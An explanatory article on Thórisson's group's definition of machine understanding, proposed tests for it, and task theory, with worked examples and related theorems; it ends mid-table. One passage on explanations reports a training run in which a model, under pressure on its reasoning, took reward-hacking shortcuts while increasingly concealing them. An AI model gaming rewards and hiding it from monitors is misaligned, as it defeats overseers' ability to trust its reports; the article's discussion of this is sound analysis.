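# Machine Understanding and Task Theory in the Work of Kristinn Thórisson and CADIA

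## What did Thórisson's group mean by machine understanding?

Kristinn R. Thórisson is an Icelandic researcher in artificial intelligence (AI) at Reykjavik University. Between about 2015 and 2020, he and his colleagues studied what it would take for a machine to understand something and how anyone could tell, questions that most of the field had not addressed. They proposed a definition of understanding that is testable, at least in principle. They also called for a general theory of tasks for comparing systems that face different tests, and described cumulative learning, in which a system keeps adding to one body of knowledge without damaging what it has already learned.

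Thórisson co-founded the university's Center for Analysis and Design of Intelligent Agents (CADIA) and founded a separate research centre in Reykjavik, the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines. His main co-authors on understanding were David Kremelberg and Eric Nivel, both at the institute, and Bas Steunebrink of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA. Jordi Bieger joined him on much of the work about tasks and testing.

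Their field was artificial general intelligence (AGI), the attempt to build a machine that can learn and perform a wide range of tasks, including ones its designers did not foresee. AI began with that aim. According to the AGI Conference, mainstream research then turned to solving particular problems, and the people who still wanted the original goal gave it a new name. By 2016 they had their own yearly conference, where Thórisson's group published much of this work. In *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Thórisson argued that engineers could not reach general intelligence by building a system piece by piece, and that the system had to grow its own knowledge from a small "seed".

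The group tried this out in a system called AERA, the Auto-catalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. AERA starts with a few goals and basic types of sensation, observes what happens around it, and builds many very small models, each linking one observed thing to another as cause and effect. It runs the models forwards to make predictions and backwards from a goal to make plans.

### Correlation and causation

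Much of the group's writing about understanding relies on the difference between correlation and causation. A storm often follows when a barometer's needle drops, so someone who knows only that the two go together can forecast fairly well. But pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause a storm, because low air pressure causes both the low reading and the storm. A causal model represents these relationships, so its user can predict what would change if somebody altered a given thing.

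In *Do Machines Understand?* (2017), Thórisson and Kremelberg consider two variables, *a* and *b*, that vary together. Perhaps *a* causes *b*, *b* causes *a*, or some third thing causes both. An agent that cannot tell these cases apart cannot know whether changing *a* will affect *b*. Correlations therefore allow some prediction, they argue, but reliable action and proper explanation require knowledge of causes.

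### The definition

In *About Understanding* (2016), Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues call the thing an agent is to understand a phenomenon, $\Phi$. A phenomenon can be any part of the world $W$, such as a process, a state of affairs or a single occurrence. It consists of elements $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_n$ and the relations that couple those elements to each other and to things outside the phenomenon. These include causal and part-whole relations.

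The authors then sort the relations by where their ends lie. If $R_\Phi$ is the set of all of them, the inward relations are the ones that stay inside the phenomenon,

$$R^{in}_\Phi = R_\Phi \cap (2^\Phi \times 2^\Phi),$$

and the outward relations are whatever remains, $R^{out}_\Phi = R_\Phi \setminus R^{in}_\Phi$. (The symbol $2^\Phi$ stands for all the groups of elements that one can pick out of $\Phi$, so a relation may tie several elements to several others.) The outward relations make up the phenomenon's context.

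The agent has a set of models, $M_\Phi$, which are information structures it can use to predict the phenomenon $\Phi$, explain it, plan towards goals that involve it, and recreate it. The group later used those four abilities as tests. How well the agent understands $\Phi$ depends on what share of its elements the models represent and how accurately they represent the relevant ones. Both factors come in degrees, so understanding does too. The researchers call it pragmatic understanding because they care about its usefulness in guiding behaviour.

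The elements of a kitchen refrigerator, for example, include a thermostat, a compressor, a refrigerant, a coil inside the cabinet where the refrigerant takes up heat, and a coil at the back where it gives the heat off. An agent with accurate models of only these elements and how they work together can work out that a stuck thermostat may leave the compressor running. It doesn't know that milk keeps longer in the cabinet, or that the heat from the back coil ends up in the kitchen. A second agent has models of only the refrigerator's outward relations. It knows that food lasts, that the electricity bill goes up and that an open door spoils the butter, but when the refrigerator stops cooling, the agent can do little beyond unplugging it and plugging it back in.

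If both agents are asked whether leaving the refrigerator door open will cool the kitchen on a hot day, the second may well say yes, since cold air comes out. The first cannot answer because it has no models of kitchens. A correct answer requires both kinds of relation. The refrigerator moves heat from one coil to the other, but with the door open both coils face the same room, and the motor adds heat of its own, so the kitchen warms up.

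The same device shows the difference between the two factors. An agent with no representation of the back coil has an incomplete set of models, while an agent that represents the coil as giving off cold has an inaccurate one. The example also shows that somebody has to choose the boundary of $\Phi$, which is easy to miss in the formulas. If the boundary encloses the whole kitchen, the flow of heat from the coil into the room becomes an inward relation.

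### Meaning, and the closed gate

Models of this kind sit ready in the agent until something happens. The 2016 paper has a companion definition for that moment. The meaning of a datum (an event, an utterance, anything the agent can perceive) is the set of its implications that bear on the agent's active goals, given what the agent knows and the situation it is in. Leaving out the time indices, one can write this as

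$$\text{Meaning}(d, A) = \text{Impl}_r(d;\, K, G, S),$$

where $K$, $G$ and $S$ are the knowledge, goals and situation of agent $A$, and the subscript $r$ keeps only the relevant implications.

Thórisson's group gives the example of an announcement that the gate for a holiday flight has closed. A traveller already past the gate has no problem, but one on the wrong side loses half of a two-week holiday because the next flight is a week away. The same announcement means different things to the two travellers because their situations differ, even though they may know equally much about airports. By the same reasoning, a stone rolling down a hill has no meaning in itself, but a two-ton stone rolling towards someone has meaning for that person.

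An agent has limited time and could go on drawing consequences from any event forever, so it has to first compute the consequences most urgent for its goals and then stop. It draws those consequences from its models, so the meaning it finds in an event depends on how well it understands the situation. A traveller with a poor model of the airline's timetable, for example, will get the meaning of the announcement wrong.

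Thórisson and Talevi (2024), in *A Theory of Foundational Meaning Generation in Autonomous Systems, Natural and Artificial*, developed this into a fuller account, building on Talevi's 2023 master's thesis, *Meaning Generation in Autonomous Grounded Systems*. They separate the semantic meaning of words from the foundational meaning that a situation has for whoever is in it. When a parrot squawks a threat, anyone can interpret the sentence, but nobody runs. To generate foundational meaning, an agent predicts what new information will lead to, adjusts its goals accordingly, and plans how to achieve them. An unbroken chain of reliable causal models must connect what it perceives to its top-level goals. The 2016 version stopped at implications, so adjusting goals and making plans are new steps. Thórisson and Talevi end by equating meaning with autonomy, which they define as the ability to act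 on one's own knowledge without calling for outside help. That seems too strong. A trainee pilot who must radio an instructor before every move has little autonomy in this sense, yet an engine warning light means a great deal to the trainee. As of May 2026, Thórisson's *Selected Publications & Presentations* listed no later paper on the subject.

### Two rejected arguments and the Chinese Room

Thórisson and Kremelberg blame two opposing habits of reasoning for how little attention AI researchers had paid to understanding. Some people hold that a machine must understand any task it performs, since it could not perform the task otherwise. Others assume that machines cannot understand anything, so each time a machine masters a task, they conclude that the task never required understanding. Either view leaves nothing about understanding to study, so researchers may as well concentrate on getting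 machines to perform tasks.

They answer the first argument by pointing out that a person or a machine can follow a list of instructions to the end without understanding any of it. An agent may also understand a task but be unable to do it for unrelated reasons, like a surgeon with a broken hand. The second argument assumes that machines cannot understand, which is the point in dispute. If both arguments fail, success at a task is not enough to show whether an agent understands it, and one has to ask what models the agent used.

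The best-known example of performance without understanding is the Chinese Room, a thought experiment the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. He imagined a person who can't read Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for handling Chinese characters. The person receives questions in Chinese and follows the rules to produce answers that a Chinese reader would take for a native speaker's. The person understands none of it, and Searle concluded that a computer running a program understands no more than the person does.

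In 2016 Thórisson and colleagues dismissed Searle's Chinese room argument as long since refuted. A year later Thórisson and Kremelberg partly accepted it. They wrote that the room does not understand, and that the person and the rulebook together have at most some weak form of understanding, although many AI researchers had argued that the understanding lies there. Their reason is that somebody else wrote the rules, and nobody in the room can check them against anything. They call such checking grounding. In their view, a system that acquired the rules itself, tested them in experience and revised them would have the beginnings of real understanding. Searle's argument would then count against expert systems, which run on hand-written rules, but not against learning machines.

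Searle could reply that a learning program is also a set of rules. The person in the room could follow those too, rewriting the rulebook whenever the rules required it, and still know no Chinese. To resist this, Thórisson and Kremelberg would have to say that the whole system understands once its models have held up against experience, which is a version of the reply they had just declined to accept for the original room. Some of their other points misread Searle. They retell the thought experiment as a translation exercise and doubt that a lookup table could translate well, but Searle's person answers questions. They also take his remark that a thinking machine would need the "causal powers" of the brain to mean that it would need knowledge of causes, though they admit that they may be reading this into the text. Searle was talking about what brains do, and a brain could have such powers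 without any knowledge of causes.

### Common sense

Hand-written knowledge was also the usual way to give machines common sense. The largest attempt was Cyc, Douglas Lenat's database of everyday facts and rules. Its builders expected it to begin learning by reading after about one million entries. In *Understanding and Common Sense* (2017), Thórisson and Kremelberg report that the expected minimum then rose to two million, and that they saw no sign of the promised change even after the database had reached seven million. According to a figure its developers published in 2006, Cyc found correct facts at most half of the time when it used the web as a source.

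Thórisson and Kremelberg argue that databases of common-sense facts fall short because the facts are too coarse. Such a database can store the observation by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, that you can pull something with a string but not push it. Yet a short piece of stiff plastic string can push things, and so can a string dipped in superglue. People can work this out because they know how matter behaves, but the builders of a database would have to foresee each case. Thórisson and Kremelberg conclude that common sense rests on understanding, and that an agent has to gain reliable everyday knowledge by building and correcting fine-grained causal models because it can't acquire that knowledge ready-made.

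They offer this as one of five hypotheses, and hope that they have not merely come to "one junction out of a thousand or a million". The caution is fair, because Cyc's failures are good evidence that hand-entered facts were not enough, but they do not show that causal models were what was missing. Language models have since learned a great deal of everyday knowledge from text without anyone writing axioms. This is consistent with the complaint about hand-coding, but it also weakens the case for another of the five hypotheses, that a system must be able to experiment in a domain to ground what it learns there.

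### Where the definition is loose

Thórisson and colleagues said they wanted a definition partly so that researchers could compare how well different systems understand. But their two factors, completeness and accuracy, rank one agent above another only when it does at least as well on both. Suppose ten elements of the refrigerator matter, and one agent represents nine of them, four wrongly, while another represents five, all correctly. The first is more complete and the second more accurate, and Thórisson and colleagues give no rule for combining the two. They also don't weight the elements, so on a plain count an agent that has missed the interior light is level with one that has missed the compressor.

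The number of elements isn't fixed, because an element can be any subdivision of the phenomenon at any level of detail. Thórisson's group partly answers this by requiring models to be as fine as the finest relevant detail. But relevance depends on goals, at least in their account of meaning. One could accept this and weight each element by how badly a mistake about it would disrupt the agent's plans, which would fit the word "pragmatic". The same models would then count as good understanding in a cook but poor understanding in a repairer.

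In 2024, Thórisson and Talevi wrote that models of the physical world are never "correct" or "true", only useful and reliable, which makes accuracy harder to define. For example, many people think of a refrigerator as a box that makes cold. This is false, but it serves them well for years, until they try to cool a kitchen with one. Under the 2016 standard of correct representation, their understanding is defective from the start, but under the 2024 standard it is hard to say when the defect begins.

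The definition also shifts somewhat in what it applies to. In 2016, understanding depended on how good an agent's models were. In *Do Machines Understand?*, Thórisson and Kremelberg imagine two systems that differ only in that one can extend its own knowledge and the other cannot, and they conclude that the second does not understand. But both systems hold the same models, so by the 2016 definition they understand equally well. Perhaps the best repair is to distinguish the understanding an agent has now from its capacity to gain more.

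Philosophers disagree about what understanding adds to knowledge. Thórisson and colleagues write that Stephen Grimm considers gaining understanding a greater achievement than gaining knowledge, and that Jonathan Kvanvig takes the opposite view. They seem to be wrong about Kvanvig, whose book is known for arguing that understanding has a value that knowledge lacks. Grimm is close to the group on another point. He wrote a paper titled "Understanding as Knowledge of Causes", and Thórisson and Kremelberg describe understanding as a particular kind of grounded knowledge. Kvanvig emphasises grasping how the parts of a body of information fit together. Gärdenfors (2010), a cognitive scientist at Lund, similarly ties understanding to the coherence of a cognitive system and to how the system evaluates that coherence.

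The group can partly accommodate this, since its models must represent relations as well as parts. Self-evaluation is harder to accommodate. Thórisson and three other researchers organised a workshop on understanding at AGI-17 (2017), and their call for it opens by observing that most people without training would turn down an offer to climb Mount Everest and could easily explain why. Such people know the limits of their competence. Neither of the two factors measures that knowledge, unless one treats the agent's own abilities as another phenomenon for it to understand.

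It is also an open question whether all explanation has to be causal, as Downes, who writes on knowledge and learning, notes in a short survey of kinds of understanding. The 2016 definition allows non-causal relations, but the argument for it relies mostly on intervention. This helps little with mathematics, where nobody can change one fact to see what happens to another.

Thórisson and Kremelberg deliberately leave consciousness out of their definition because they want a notion that researchers can measure. They give little or no weight to Searle's appeals to conscious experience as an argument against machine understanding. Anyone who thinks that the experience of grasping something is essential to understanding will say that they have defined something else. *Understanding without Consciousness* (2026) supports Thórisson and Kremelberg by distinguishing the structure of meaning from conscious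 access to it. But agreement about consciousness does not settle which machines understand. The paper credits large language models with sensitivity to meaning, whereas Talevi wrote in 2023 that such models neglect meaning's changing and subjective side.

*The Ontic-Epistemic Distinction* explores a more demanding possibility, that symbols gain meaning for an agent only when its survival, or something equally far-reaching, is at stake. Thórisson and Talevi also tie meaning to an agent's top-level goals, but they allow a designer to assign those goals, as when a vacuum cleaner is built to keep floors clean. They do not discuss whether an assigned goal can make anything matter to the machine itself.

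## How would one test whether a machine understands, and has any passed?

Thórisson's group defined understanding by the quality of an agent's models. Because an outsider usually cannot inspect those models, the group proposed testing four abilities that they give the agent: predicting a phenomenon, achieving goals that involve it, explaining it, and creating or re-creating it. In *Evaluating Understanding* (2017), Bieger and Thórisson worked out how an examiner might test each ability, but they did not report trying the tests on any system.

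The list runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest. Prediction comes first because correlations are often enough for it, as with the barometer. To achieve a goal, they argue, an agent has to know what would cause it. But an agent can sometimes reach a goal through "hacks" and "back doors", so they rank explanation higher. To explain a result, the agent has to pick out the causes responsible for it. Re-creation comes last and requires the agent to produce a model detailed enough to reproduce the phenomenon's essential features, so anything missing from the agent's understanding should also be missing from the model. For example, an examiner might hand over one AND gate and three NOT gates and ask for an OR gate. An agent that understands all three kinds of gate can work out that "A or B" is the same as "not both not-A and not-B", and wire the parts accordingly.

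They want all four tests because a system may pass any one of them by memorising, or fail it despite having good models, perhaps because it can't put an explanation into words. They think a system without understanding is unlikely to pass all four. In the goal test, they accept a workable plan in place of a performance to try to keep irrelevant skills from affecting the result. For example, a robot that has to drive a car also needs models of its own cameras and arms, and a clumsy arm doesn't show that it misunderstands cars.

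### Building a prediction test

In a prediction test, the examiner gives the system some facts, each consisting of a variable $V$, a time $t$ and the variable's state $S$ at that time. Each question has the same form with something left blank. The system must predict what value a variable will have at a certain time if the state is blank, or when the variable will take a certain value if the time is blank. It also attaches a confidence to each answer.

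Bieger and Thórisson's running example is a full adder, a circuit that adds three binary digits, $A$, $B$ and $C$. It outputs the sum as a two-digit binary number, with $X$ as the right-hand digit and $Y$ as the left. They put delays in the wires so that the system being tested also has to reason about time.

The reasoning a question requires depends on where the given and queried variables sit in the chain of causes. If the examiner gives the inputs and asks about the outputs, the system can use deduction, which here means working forwards from causes to effects. If $A = 1$, $B = 1$ and $C = 0$, then $X$ will be 0 and $Y$ will be 1. If the examiner gives the outputs and asks about the inputs, the system needs abduction, which means working backwards from effects to possible causes. When $X$ is 1 and $Y$ is 0, exactly one input was 1, but even someone who understands the circuit perfectly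 can't tell which, so the best answer lists all three possibilities. The examiner can also give one output and ask about the other. The system can then reason back to the shared inputs and forwards again, or just rely on a correlation.

Bieger and Thórisson recommend asking many small questions that together cover every relation, rather than giving all the inputs and asking for all the outputs. The single question would be quicker, but a wrong answer would not show which part of the circuit the system had misunderstood. Even with small questions, a system with accurate models might fail some because it cannot reason backwards, so the examiner has to find the cause of each failure.

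### The adder task

In the goal test, every variable starts at 0. The system has to make $X$ equal 1 before time 10 while an internal signal, $Q$, stays at 0. It controls $A$ and $B$, can observe but not control $C$, and knows all the delays.

It can plan by working backwards from $X$, which copies an internal signal $U$ after a delay $\tau_7$. $U$ is 1 when two other signals, $R$ and $S$, differ. $S$ copies $C$ after a delay $\tau_3$, and $R$ is 1 when exactly one of $A$ and $B$ is 1 (after any delay on their wires). Writing $\oplus$ for "exactly one of the two is 1", this gives

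$$X(t) = U(t-\tau_7) = R(t-\tau_7) \oplus C(t-\tau_7-\tau_3).$$

Suppose that $Q$ is 1 when $A$ and $B$ are both 1, which is a standard signal inside a full adder. Once the delays have run their course, the eight possible inputs lead to these results:

| $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | $X$ | $Y$ | $Q$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | goal missed |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | success |
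| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | success |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | forbidden |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | success |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | goal missed |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | goal missed |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | forbidden |

If $C$ is 0, exactly one of $A$ and $B$ must be 1. If $C$ is 1, both must be 0, because setting both to 1 also produces the right $X$ but breaks the rule about $Q$. (If $Q$ were just a delayed copy of $B$, then $B$ could never be 1. Keeping $B$ at 0 and setting $A$ to the opposite of $C$ works with either wiring.)

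Timing also matters. Suppose $\tau_3$ is 2, $\tau_7$ is 3, and a change in $A$ or $B$ takes one time step to reach $R$. To get $X = 1$ at time 9, the system needs $U = 1$ at time 6. $S$ will then reflect the value of $C$ at time 4, so the system can read $C$ then and set $A$ and $B$ at time 5. If $C$ reached $S$ instantly, the system would have to act at time 5 without knowing what $C$ would be at time 6. Bieger and Thórisson point out that the task may be impossible if $\tau_3$ is short enough and an opponent controls $C$.

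A system that knows only correlations can go wrong here. In the table, $X$ is 1 in three of the four rows where $Y$ is 0, and in only one of the four where $Y$ is 1. If all eight inputs are equally likely, the system can predict $X$ from $Y$ correctly three times in four. But forcing the $Y$ wire to 0 would not change $X$, just as pushing the barometer's needle does not change the weather. The system can also go wrong if it has watched the circuit only while $B$ and $C$ were both 0. In its records $X$ always follows $A$, so it will set $A$ to 1 even when $C$ is 1, and fail.

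However, a system could also pass the test without representing any of the gates, by learning through trial and error to set $A$ to the opposite of $C$ at the right moment. Such a system would fail if the examiner changed the delays, whereas one with a model of the circuit could work out the new timings. One success at a fixed task is therefore weak evidence of a causal model, and continued success after the examiner alters the circuit is much better.

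### The S1 experiment

In 2016 Thórisson and colleagues applied their four criteria to S1, an agent they had built on AERA. S1 watched two people in mock television interviews for 20 hours. Its designers had given it some basic types of sensation and a few top-level goals (one for the interviewer's role and four for the interviewee's), but no grammar or rules of conversation. S1 then took part itself in over 20 minutes of recorded interaction with people.

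It learned to take turns, keep to time limits, interpret and use gestures such as pointing, and work out what "it", "this" and "that" referred to. It once asked which releases more greenhouse gases, making a plastic bottle or making a glass one. Its 73 utterances contained four minor grammatical errors, and the researchers found no errors in the other skills.

The group published these results in 2014, two years before the definition of understanding, so the tests were not designed around the four criteria. Thórisson and colleagues consider prediction and goal achievement clearly demonstrated, but explanation and re-creation only partly. Even the partial credit for explanation looks generous. They gave it because AERA stores its models in human-readable form, but a year later Bieger and Thórisson wrote that printing out everything a system knows is not enough to explain something, and that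 the system must select the causes that answer the question.

The results on the first two tests are also less certain than they sound. S1 had a vocabulary of about 100 words, and Thórisson and colleagues limit their claim of correct behaviour to the kinds of situation it had already observed. Nobody changed the rules of the interview to see whether it could adjust. The team infers from S1's good performance that its models were complete and accurate, but Thórisson and Kremelberg argued a year later that performing a task does not prove that one understands it. The S1 paper includes no baseline, such as a program that recombined phrases from the same 20 hours, and no replication by another laboratory. S1 showed that a system could learn considerable conversational skill from watching people, with very little built in. This was a real achievement for 2014, but it does not establish whether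 S1 had learned causes or only regular patterns.

### Does achieving goals require a causal model?

The trial-and-error learner shows that an agent can achieve a fixed goal without a causal model. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) of Google DeepMind asked what an agent needs if its environment changes. In their set-up, the agent is told how an intervention has changed the environment and must decide what to do without further training. Its regret, $\delta$, is how much worse it does on average than the best possible decision rule. Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent's regret stays low across a large enough set of changes, its decisions contain an approximate causal model of the environment. For small regret, the bound on the model's error grows in proportion to the regret, and with no regret the model is exact.

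The barometer gives a feel for the proof. Suppose an agent must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Told that somebody has pushed the needle down, a good agent ignores the reading, but told that the air pressure has really dropped, it takes the umbrella. Its two choices reveal which way the causation runs. One can also learn how strong the effects are by offering it a gamble between two changes. If carrying the umbrella is better by an amount $g$ under the first change and worse by $l$ under the second, the best choice switches when the probability of the first change passes

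$$p^* = \frac{l}{g + l}.$$

The switching point therefore gives the ratio of $g$ to $l$. Richens and Everitt reconstruct the causal model from many such switching points.

Richens and Everitt conclude that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", by which they mean a causal model. This is close to what Thórisson's group had argued, and gives the idea better support than the group had at the time. When Thórisson and colleagues argued that an agent's models must be as detailed as the phenomenon requires, they cited Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and Everitt point out that its theorem shows much less than its title suggests. It proves only that some optimal controller is a fixed function of the system's state, and that controller could do the same thing whatever happens.

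The 2024 theorem applies only to agents that can cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, and its proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as a diagnosis or a forecast. The proof therefore excludes the adder task, where the agent changes $X$ through $A$ and $B$. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, dealt with agents that do act on their environment. They considered agents that can pursue many different goals, each made of up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some other state. Richens and colleagues proved that one can calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ of this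 probability just from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For example, if $P$ is one half and the agent is as good as possible at goals with up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1. The same limit holds for an agent with only a quarter of the best possible success rate if it can handle goals with up to 201 steps. The method again relies on choices. The agent is asked to achieve either of two incompatible goals, and its choice shows which goal it treats as more likely to succeed. Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They recovered the probabilities fairly accurately, even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

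They also proved that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not contain such a model. And an agent that can handle new goals in a familiar environment may need less causal knowledge than one that can handle new environments. If two things always change together, the first agent can plan without knowing which causes the other, but the second may need to know. So Thórisson's group was right about agents that must adapt to many kinds of change, but its claim about goals in general was too broad.

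The 2025 proof assumes that the agent can observe its whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can observe only part of their environment. But Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that a model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term "world model" for everything from video generators to learned simulators. Finding a world model in this looser sense does not show that a system has a causal model.

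### Do trained neural networks have such models?

In 2016 Thórisson and colleagues contrasted AERA's readable models with artificial neural networks, whose knowledge, they wrote, "cannot be symbolically mapped to the domain". Later work contradicts this, at least for the board game Othello. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves without showing it a board. Researchers could read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different board position, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions unlike any in the training data.

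Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, give the best evidence I would put on the other side.

Researchers simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further to output the force of gravity on a planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its outputs. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and left out distance. When they gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

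Vafa and colleagues compare this to the difference between Johannes Kepler, who could predict orbits, and Isaac Newton, who could explain them and apply the same laws elsewhere. It is also a good reason to rank prediction as the crudest of the four tests.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. Networks that nearly always chose legal moves did poorly when retrained on new tasks that depended on the board. When they had one network reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces but still got the set of legal moves right. This is compatible with the earlier Othello result, because a network can represent enough of the board to do the task it was trained for and still not draw on the whole board when it learns a new task.

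These results also don't conflict with the theorems, which are about agents that can adapt or pursue goals over many steps. The orbit network only predicted the next position, and it failed when its task changed. Its failure doesn't show that neural networks in general cannot learn physical laws. Vafa and colleagues note that Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation in 2023 from a network with his laws of motion built in. The orbit network had 109 million parameters, far fewer than current language models, and was trained only on orbits. Larger systems would have to be tested directly to find out how much causal knowledge they have.

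### Can one trust a system's explanations?

Bieger and Thórisson set a demanding standard for explanation. Suppose one input of an AND gate has been 1 all along and the output turns on when the other input becomes 1. A good explanation cites the input that changed, although both were necessary. The examiner should also be able to ask for more detail. If a system says that a picture shows a dog because it has fur and two ears, the examiner might ask why it identified a certain patch as an ear. To help expose memorised answers, Bieger and Thórisson suggest asking about unfamiliar cases, such as how a system that knows tennis would play in microgravity.

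When they wrote this in 2017, almost no AI system could explain anything in this way. Language models now produce fluent explanations of most subjects, and they are trained on many explanations written by people. This weakens the case for ranking explanation above goal achievement. A system may reproduce an explanation of how an adder works and still fail to control one after someone changes its delays, so achieving a goal in an altered circuit may be better evidence of understanding than a good explanation of the original.

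A system's account of its own behaviour can also be unreliable. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Google looked for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task as intended. During training, words to do with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure caused the change. The first run was small and was not part of any released model.

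Bieger and Thórisson distinguish between a system's understanding of a phenomenon and people's understanding of the system's decisions, and Google's result concerns the second. A system whose explanations conceal its shortcuts may understand the task well. But the result matters for their test whenever an examiner treats an explanation as evidence of which models a system used. Checking the explanation against behaviour is safer. If the explanation is that the system set $A$ to 1 because $C$ was 0, the examiner can change $C$ and see whether $A$ changes.

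## What is a task theory, and what would it allow?

In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (2016), Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues argued that AI research needed a general account of the properties of tasks, so that researchers could compare tasks, take them apart, vary them and build new ones. If one system plays a board game well and another answers quiz questions well, there is no general way to work out from the two tasks which is harder. An examiner who changes a delay in Bieger and Thórisson's adder knows exactly what has changed, because the whole circuit is on paper, but tests of AI systems are rarely specified that fully.

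Thórisson and his colleagues contrast AI with aircraft design. Engineers who need an airliner to carry 300 passengers across the Atlantic within eight hours can turn that task into a preliminary design. They can then vary the wind speed, humidity or runway length in a simulation, and they can interpret the results because they know how wind acts on a wing. In AI, by contrast, moving a system from one game to another changes an unknown number of things at once.

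Thórisson and colleagues agree that a tester who wants to learn about an agent should hold its task and environment constant, but they consider a universal set of tests impossible, because it would have to be usable by every system and also tell every pair of systems apart. Tests that the weakest system can attempt are unlikely to separate the two strongest. Any agreed set would also go out of date as systems improved, and it would reward specialists built to pass it, the opposite of what AGI researchers want. Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, also from 2016, call the search for a standard set "futile" and would rather test each system on tasks that suit it and then work out how the tasks relate.

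This requires some measure of distance between tasks. If $N(X)$ and $N(Y)$ are lists of measured properties of tasks $X$ and $Y$, Bieger and colleagues define the distance as

$$D(X, Y) = f(N(X), N(Y)),$$

where $f$ can be any standard way of measuring the distance between two lists of numbers, such as the straight-line distance. Suppose two delivery jobs differ by 3 minutes and 4 kilojoules. The straight-line distance between them is 5. But if one measures the time in seconds, the distance becomes about 180 and the energy hardly counts. Somebody has to decide how many kilojoules a minute is worth, and physics doesn't settle that.

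Thórisson and colleagues want a theory that would let people do six things:

1. compare tasks, whether or not they are similar;
2. describe a task, or part of one, more abstractly or more concretely;
3. estimate the time, energy and other resources a task takes, and what errors cost;
4. characterise its complexity with measures such as how much the performer can observe and how late feedback arrives;
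5. break it down into subtasks and their smallest elements;
6. construct new tasks by combining or varying old ones, or from a specification.

Thórisson and his colleagues wanted a task theory for other uses besides testing. With one, a teacher could build a series of exercises leading up to a hard task, and a designer could predict how much energy a robot would need before building it.

### Worlds, bodies and tasks

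The group's definitions start with a world,

$$W = \langle V, F, S_0, D, R \rangle.$$

$V$ is the set of variables, meaning everything that can change or hold a value. $F$ is the world's dynamics, or laws of nature, which turn each state into the next, so that $S_{t+\delta} = F(S_t)$. $S_0$ is the initial state, $D$ gives the values each variable may take, and $R$ contains relations that always hold. An environment is a view of part of the world, with some of its variables and the laws that govern them.

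A state gives every variable a value, and it is valid if it satisfies every relation in $R$. People rarely know or care about every variable, so the group mostly uses partial states, which give values to only some variables and allow a margin of error.

An agent consists of a controller, which is its mind, and a body. The body is two lists, $B = \langle V_S, V_A \rangle$, of the variables the controller can read and those it can set. A problem consists of an initial state, goal states to reach and failure states to avoid. It becomes a task when someone assigns it to an agent. How they communicate it is part of the task, so an agent that gets a full description in advance has a different task from one that gets only occasional rewards.

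Thórisson and colleagues count the body as part of the task-environment, but not the mind. The body limits what any learner could do in that situation, however clever. If the description of a task also included facts about the learner's mind, a tester could not tell whether a poor result came from a hard task or a weak learner.

Every task has to include time and energy because every action, perception and thought uses some of both. Leaving them out means assuming they are unlimited, and with unlimited time even random behaviour would eventually solve most problems. Including time also removes the common distinction between reaching a state and maintaining it. A state has to last at least long enough for someone to detect it, so reaching it means maintaining it briefly.

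### The driving example

Thórisson and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a car of mass 2 on a frictionless surface. It starts at rest at position 2 with 10 units of energy and has to get past position 10 before time 5 with some energy left. The controller can read only the car's position and set only its power, $P$, between 0 and 10.

All the energy goes into motion, so at constant power a car of mass $m$ has speed $\sqrt{2Pt/m}$ after time $t$. Adding up the distance gives

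$$x = \tfrac{2}{3}\sqrt{\tfrac{2P}{m}}\; t^{3/2}, \quad\text{and so}\quad t = \left(\frac{144}{P}\right)^{1/3}$$

for a mass of 2 and a distance of 8.

The 2016 paper gives two runs, and neither meets the stated goal. At full power the car runs out of energy after 1 second and coasts the rest of the way. It arrives in good time, but with nothing left. At a power of 0.15 it saves most of its energy but takes almost twice the time allowed. The same equations also give runs that succeed:

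| Run | Arrival time | Energy used | Goal met? | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full power until empty | 2.863 | 10 | No, no energy left | 2016 paper |
| Constant power of 0.15 | 9.865 | 1.48 | No, too late | 2016 paper |
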